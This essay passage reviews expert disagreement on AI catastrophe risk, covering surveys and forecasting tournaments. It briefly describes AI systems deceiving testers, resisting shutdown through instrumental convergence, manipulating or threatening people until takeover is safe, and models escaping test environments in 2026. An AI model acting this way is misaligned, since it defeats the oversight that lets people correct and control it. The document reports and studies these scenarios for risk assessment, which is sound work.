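Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to respond well. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. They point out that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

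Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as a sequence in which AI becomes more capable, then gains power, then escapes control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could stop a very capable AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on making its aims safe. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop it from gaining power, with methods engineers already use in other fields, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and shutting it down automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

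Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI that pretended to be safe could pass such tests, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly by using other AI systems to detect it.

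Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, and much of their evidence comes from economic history. By Ballantyne's standard they are trespassing as much as Hinton is, although they rely on specialists, such as the economic historian Paul David on electricity. Their conclusion is about society, but that alone doesn't make them the experts on society a listener may want to hear from.

Their essay also leaves room for a substantial risk. They describe the outcome they consider most typical but give no probabilities, because they think AI has neither similar past events nor a precise model from which to calculate them. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3.6%, or even 20%, also thinks it probably won't happen. And they exclude military AI, where governments at war might be least willing to wait for careful testing.

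Nineteen months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) kept the main argument. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They criticise both people who ignore such delays and people who treat them as permanent, and want to find out whether drug testing could safely become faster. They also call resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

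Kapoor and colleagues now plan to look for early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a sudden breakthrough. Kapoor and colleagues still doubt most forecasts of explosive progress, because these rely on tasks whose answers are easy to check. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

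Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, belongs to the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. This is good evidence that AI can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it gains power quickly, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

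The AI Futures Project's main argument doesn't depend on how quickly doctors adopt AI. An AI company can use its newest model for its own research immediately, without persuading a hospital committee or regulator. If that research soon produced much better AI, slow adoption everywhere else would no longer protect anyone. The group expected this kind of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. It adds that a company with a superintelligence could use it to influence officials and remove the remaining obstacles.

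Members of both camps later co-wrote an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual, yearly improvement that followed earlier inventions. Their dispute about society therefore depends heavily on how much automated research would speed up AI, which is a technical question.

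A government that needs three years to respond to a serious failure could respond three times during a ten-year transition. It could not respond even once in a year and a half, the period over which Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress might rise tenfold. Political scientists know more than computer scientists about how quickly governments act, but they don't know how much time governments will have, so AI researchers can contribute something even to the social part of the forecast.

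The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 are evidence for both camps. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's risks come mainly from its use, not its development, but these models reached real computer systems while their developers were still testing them. Slow adoption doesn't protect against that. But the companies discovered the escapes and announced them, which is the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

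Some AI researchers think society would have many chances to step in even if superintelligence arrived. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a system would still need people to run its mines, power stations and chip factories. It would depend on them until they had automated the whole economy, and they could stop automating at any stage. Carlsmith thinks an AI might get people to work for it by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them, and might behave well until it was safe to stop. Richards and colleagues do consider manipulation, and propose training people to recognise it, as companies do with fraudulent emails. Such training might be enough against a clumsy system, but people can't intervene if they don't realise they have the chance.

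In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's most important questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were mostly about whether lethal technologies would appear and whether AI would demonstrate harmful power-seeking. In many cases, answering one group's questions would not persuade the other. A breakthrough in alignment, for instance, might greatly reassure Hinton but hardly affect someone who had never expected AI to seek power.

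### What AI researchers know about AI risk

Many AI researchers have never studied whether developers can make an AI's aims safe, even though it looks like a question for them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% responded, and the final sample was 111. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Larger surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers as a whole believe, but Field also asked respondents how much they knew about the study of AI risk.

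Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. But these were only tendencies. Overall, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

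One of the ideas Field asked about was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals. An AI that wants to cure a disease and an AI that wants to win at chess would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. Either could resist being switched off without hating people or valuing survival for its own sake. This is a large part of why some researchers expect capable AI to seek power.

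Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, so the share who had heard of it must be higher. Still, 63% had at most heard of it, so most respondents knew little about one of the central arguments for the danger.

However, people can understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or had only heard of it, although many of them had probably done it. It means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training examples, which is very ordinary in machine learning. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

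Respondents who knew less about AI risk research were less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 25 people were in the familiar group, though, so 15% is about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

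Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, sceptics would become more worried as they learned more, and their present calm would deserve less weight. But people's views on AI risk could also affect how much they learn about it. People who are already frightened of AI have more reason to read about alignment than people who find the basic idea silly. Similarly, people who know the most astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than others do, but that doesn't mean sceptics should defer to them.

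The sample makes this harder to settle. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where Field carried out the study. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the academics and engineers, so even about ten of them could account for part of the correlation between knowing the terms and being worried. Field also acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

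Field ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts chosen at random. Three, including one by Stuart Russell, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Those who read the warnings did not become significantly more worried. This counts slightly against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But each text took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment can't show what months of study would do, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text.

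The survey can't show that sceptics are wrong because they are uninformed, but it suggests that many people who know a great deal about building AI know little about the technical study of its dangers. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

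A Turing Award for work on neural networks doesn't make someone an expert on whether a superintelligence's aims can be made safe. Evan Hubinger, whose job is alignment, is probably a better source on that question than Hinton or LeCun. But specialists in AI risk are a self-selected group. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI risk, many of them his friends and colleagues, are "heavily selected for being concerned", and he expects this to distort his judgement in ways he can't fully correct.

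## What AI experts believe as a group

Journalists quote Hinton and LeCun partly because both hold strong views, and everyone who signs a warning agrees with it, so neither the quotes nor the signatures show what an ordinary AI researcher thinks. Carlsmith's worried friends don't show this either. Surveys can show whether the well-known researchers' views are typical. They can't establish how dangerous AI is, but Hinton is harder to dismiss as an eccentric if many other people who understand AI systems share some of his concern.

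### A median of 5%

The best-known figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 the group invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results.

In one question, participants had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of participants gave it at least 10%.

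Each participant also answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which people might survive but would lose control of their future.

| Wording of the question | People | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
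| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If nine people say 5% and one person says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

The answers to the second wording are inconsistent with the answers to the first. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet people who read about loss of control gave higher estimates, by a margin too large to be chance, and the same thing happened in 2022. Naming a cause presumably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

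The wording of the question also affected the researchers' forecasts of AI progress. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of the same for every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain why the forecasts for two such similar events are about 70 years apart.

The 5% is a rough figure, but concern about extremely bad outcomes extended beyond pessimists. About 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Some 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. They were almost evenly split on speed, with 35% preferring slower progress over the next five years and 38% preferring faster. And 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come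 largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, so many participants must have seen some danger themselves while thinking the public worried for the wrong reasons.

These answers date from October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 it still listed the results as "coming soon" on its website.

### What worries researchers most

Extinction seems much less prominent in researchers' minds when nobody asks about it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey sent in the summer of 2024 to almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI-related papers. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4% were about alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation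 (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common. In the same survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London (UCL), concludes that its survey "suggests not". This goes too far. When asked what worries them most, a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may name misinformation, because it is already happening. All 4,260 researchers could have held that view, and none of them would then have named extinction. Some of those who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered pandemics.

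O'Donovan and colleagues make a better argument against AI Impacts when they say that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future. Their own question doesn't ask for probabilities, so the answers show that most researchers worry mainly about more immediate harms, but not how likely they think extinction is.

In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public. People who know more about AI therefore seem to have greater hopes for it, but often no less fear.

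### Panels of specialists

AI Impacts and the UCL team surveyed AI researchers, most of whom don't study AI's effects on society. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has recruited a broader panel of experts that it surveys monthly. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The surveys also cover the general public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of very accurate short-range forecasts.

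*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Their forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the median estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

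Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it would leave governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project over the same social question.

The 2% and 10% estimates each assume a particular rate of progress, so neither is the experts' overall estimate. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post announcing the panel, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Using that figure and treating every other future as slow gives 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8% by 2100. This result is shaky because the experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute corrected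 its report after readers pointed this out. "Slow" also describes progress only up to 2030. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050, so a slow start leaves decades for very capable AI to arrive before 2100.

A third group of experts gave higher numbers for a much milder event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists in AI's harms assessed 24 kinds of risk for the following five years. The specialists rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people assessed each risk.

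An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. If companies and governments took no new measures against AI's risks, the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest average estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. With practical, cost-effective measures, that average fell to 12%, but no risk's average fell below 5%.

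Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance that at least one of the 18 risks leads to catastrophe by 2030, and they warn against calculating it as if the risks were independent. That calculation would give at least 85%, but the risks overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The most worried group is also the smallest. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The question did not mention AI, and at least one person was thinking mostly of nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction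 below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. That person's answer could therefore inflate an estimate of existential risk even if they had little fear of a catastrophe.

### Why the figures can't be compared directly

| Who answered, and when | Event | By when | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
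| Mixed panel of experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | Median 2% |
| The same panel | The same event | 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Median 10% |
| Specialists in AI's harms, September–November 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Dangerous capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | No new measures | Mean 21.5% |
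| The same specialists | The same event | 2030 | Practical measures | Mean 12% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the panel's definition of catastrophe requires roughly 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's threshold. Losses of $100 billion would also meet the Delphi threshold, even if nobody died. Reported US cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. Worldwide losses from fraud and hacking could then pass $100 billion.

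The panel's definition of catastrophe also differs from AI Impacts' category of extinction or disempowerment. The panel would count AI killing a billion people, even if the rest recovered, but not machines taking permanent control of a peaceful world. AI Impacts would count only the takeover.

The panel's estimates differed at least twelvefold depending on how the harm was defined. The median estimate was a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date, it was only 1% or 5%, depending on the speed of progress.

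The most comparable estimates in the table are those of the AI researchers and the safety leaders. Both groups estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment over roughly the rest of this century. The researchers' median was 5%, and the leaders' was 25%. The leaders' question covered every cause, and they answered more than two years later, after much progress in AI. But part of the gap must come from differences between the two groups of people.

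Disagreement is easier to measure within each survey, where everyone answered the same question. When AI Impacts asked about extinction from future AI advances, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points, almost four times the median. The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. AI experts very often treat catastrophe as a serious possibility, but they disagree widely about how likely it is.

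### Can a survey answer be trusted?

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not take part. Of those who did, 47% gave extinction at least a 10% chance. If none of the others would have done so, the share among everyone invited would be about 7%.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She thinks such a large bias is very unlikely. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so most people had no reason to base their decision to take part on their views about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part, but only about 10% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social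 effects of superhuman machines. Among people who had thought little or hardly at all about those effects, the median answer was still 5%.

Margaret Mitchell, the former leader of Google's AI ethics team, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that people with less email to answer, often junior ones, are more likely to respond. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports an earlier survey, from 2019, supports her. Researchers who took part had weaker publication and citation records than those who did not, and were more likely to work in universities. But in the peer-reviewed version of the AI Impacts paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that senior and junior researchers gave similar estimates of the likelihood of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had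 left out the AI ethics conferences, whose attendees study AI's harms most closely. Grace's reply doesn't address this, and nobody knows how those attendees' answers would change the median.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some made people assume that machines will outperform humans at everything. He is right that the question with five outcomes makes this assumption. But the three questions specifically about extinction don't, and average estimates were higher on those, so the assumption can't explain why researchers sounded worried.

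Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace has a weaker answer to this objection. She acknowledges that nobody knows exactly which disasters participants had in mind, and that some wrote about dangers other than extinction. A headline that gives AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity therefore overstates what the researchers claimed.

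Dietterich also doubts that most participants analyze the risk carefully. Grace's evidence against bias strengthens this objection. If people who have barely thought about superhuman machines give the same 5% as everybody else, 5% may just be what a cautious person writes for something unlikely but not absurd. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the date by which researchers gave superhuman machines an even chance moved 13 years earlier, and one might expect that to have changed their estimate of the danger.

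Someone with little practice at estimating probabilities who writes 5% might mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of almost a million when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her result. She argues that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and notes that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. Her first argument is persuasive. The second is weaker, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to think about it.

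Critics also point to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American notes AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little need to please anyone, and that she spent much of the funding on paying participants in order to reduce bias. Funders could more easily have influenced which questions she asked than how thousands of researchers answered them.

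Surveys by other teams have also found that researchers are concerned, to varying degrees. In the 2019 survey, the median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes only a 2% chance. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers working on language and computing, 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Grace thinks researchers' forecasts are worth having, though she doesn't claim they are reliable. Her reasons are that people often assume nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and that governments act on somebody's guess about the future whether or not they admit it. Her claim that some researchers worry doesn't depend on the views of those who didn't respond to the survey, because about 1,200 published AI researchers gave human extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. That is too many to call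 the concern a fringe view.

### Who becomes an expert on AI

People choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 computer science graduates think AI is very dangerous. If 10% of the worried graduates go into AI safety, but only 0.5% of the others do, the field gains 100 worried people and 45 unworried ones. Before they learn anything on the job, about 69% of these new researchers think AI is very dangerous, compared with 10% of all graduates.

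The same process can make the people who build AI look unworried. If 30% of the unworried graduates take jobs making AI more capable, but only 5% of the worried ones do, that field gains 2,700 unworried people and 50 worried ones. Fewer than 2% of its researchers will think AI is very dangerous. A journalist who interviewed both groups would find that they disagreed sharply, even though everyone in them had kept the opinion they held at graduation.

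Groups of experts also become more uniform in their views as members who change their minds leave. A safety researcher who stops believing in the danger has less reason to stay, and an engineer who becomes frightened may resign, as Jacob Coxon did.

The surveys contain signs of this but can't prove it. Everyone at the February 2026 summit had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so a median of 25% is not surprising. The safety researchers in Field's survey were also much more worried than the academics and engineers. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts who volunteer for a study of AI's risks may be unusually concerned about those risks, especially the ones they study themselves. In the UCL survey, however, company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much.

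Selection at the leading AI companies is more complicated, because people who think superhuman AI is impossible have little reason to work on building it. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (about 5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in very powerful AI seems to go with both fear and enthusiasm, so a company that attracts such believers will employ an unusual number of people who expect AI to transform the world, for better or worse.

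Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed entered machine learning for reasons unrelated to extinction, so self-selection probably affects their views on AI risk less than it affects those of safety researchers or company staff. They have also thought about the risk less. The people who have studied it most tend to be those who already took it seriously, so an outsider can't find a large group that is both well informed about AI risk and free of this selection.

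One way to avoid this problem is to survey the same people again, so that changes in the group's membership can't explain changes in its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for AI's overall importance. Among experts who answered both the first and eighth rounds, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. If the institute also repeats its questions about catastrophe with the same people, it can see whether their fear changes too.

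## How accurate expert forecasts and scientists' past warnings have been

Repeating a survey can show whether experts are growing more worried, but testing whether they are right requires comparing their recorded predictions with what happened. Researchers have begun to do this for AI. There is also a longer and much messier record of eminent scientists who warned of disasters or told the public not to worry.

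### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes how the forecasting exercise worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for further debate. Finally, everyone saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own forecasts one last time. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

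The organisers paid for accuracy only on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030, because they could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for guessing what the other participants will say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

The tournament counted it as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. In a summary written with the organisers, Hadshar gives these median estimates for AI:

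| Event caused by AI | By when | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as 2%, which is between the two groups' estimates.

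A gap this large can reverse a decision. Clancy used the tournament's pandemic forecasts to work out whether faster scientific progress is worth the risk that someone uses it to engineer a deadly virus. He calculated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. If the long-run future matters a good deal, speeding up science can look like a mistake under the experts' forecasts but well worth the risk under the superforecasters'.

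The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI must come from different views of how fragile the world is in general, as Cowen suspected.

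The experts in the tournament differed from people like Hinton. Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most of his fellow superforecasters, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his impression that the organisers chose experts who had published something respectable on one of the risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts probably included many people who had entered the field because they were already worried.

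### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's forecasts over a few months of discussion. The organisers had hoped that the two groups would persuade each other by combining the experts' knowledge of the subject with the superforecasters' forecasting skill. The spread of the superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38%, while the spread of the experts' estimates grew by 35%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the organisers went back to a few participants and found that most didn't want to change their answers.

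Karger and colleagues would find this puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. Each side had learned that a large group of informed people disagreed with it several times over, and that disagreement is evidence. The result is easier to understand if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. As support, Karger and colleagues point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried other people would be.

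The first of these findings has a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045, and thinks the danger begins with it, has no reason to make an unusual forecast for 2024.

The format may also have been part of the problem. McCluskey thought that 59 questions were too many to discuss in depth, and he couldn't get many superforecasters to look closely enough at recent AI progress to see why he disagreed with them. Other participants complained online about slow exchanges of written notes with anonymous teammates. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

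So the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single subject. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. These estimates hardly changed, although the institute's research director says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants put in perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and came to understand one another's arguments well.

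The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the best one the institute found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20. For example, an independent evaluator such as METR might conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the worried group's.

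The two groups disagreed less about what AI will eventually be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human population or wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go wrong. That matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do this decade, but the sceptics did not think AI was safe.

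### The first answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 individual questions had answers. Four of them measured progress in AI. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text. The fourth question asked when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

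| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters much more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. All four questions depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are far from independent, and their combined weight as evidence is probably closer to that of one question than of four. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1.

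The experts did worse on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had predicted faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and clean energy, and they were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have been right because they understood AI, or because experts expect a lot from whatever technology they study and AI happened to meet those expectations.

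Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither beat the very simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, an improvement about as large as moving someone from the middle of the field to the top sixth.

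The organisers also checked whether the most accurate short-term forecasters were more or less worried about extinction than the rest, hoping to learn whose views on it to trust. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero.

These results do little to settle the disagreement between Hinton's critics and his admirers. The tournament doesn't show that good forecasters consider AI risk small, since the good forecasters in it were as divided as the bad ones. The experts' better forecasts of benchmark scores also don't show that their 3% estimate is more accurate than 0.38%. Benchmark scores are evidence of how capable AI will become, which is the first step toward a catastrophe, but they have little bearing on whether governments would step in. The success of the "no change" rule isn't reassuring either, because the rule would predict human survival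 even in the year humanity went extinct.

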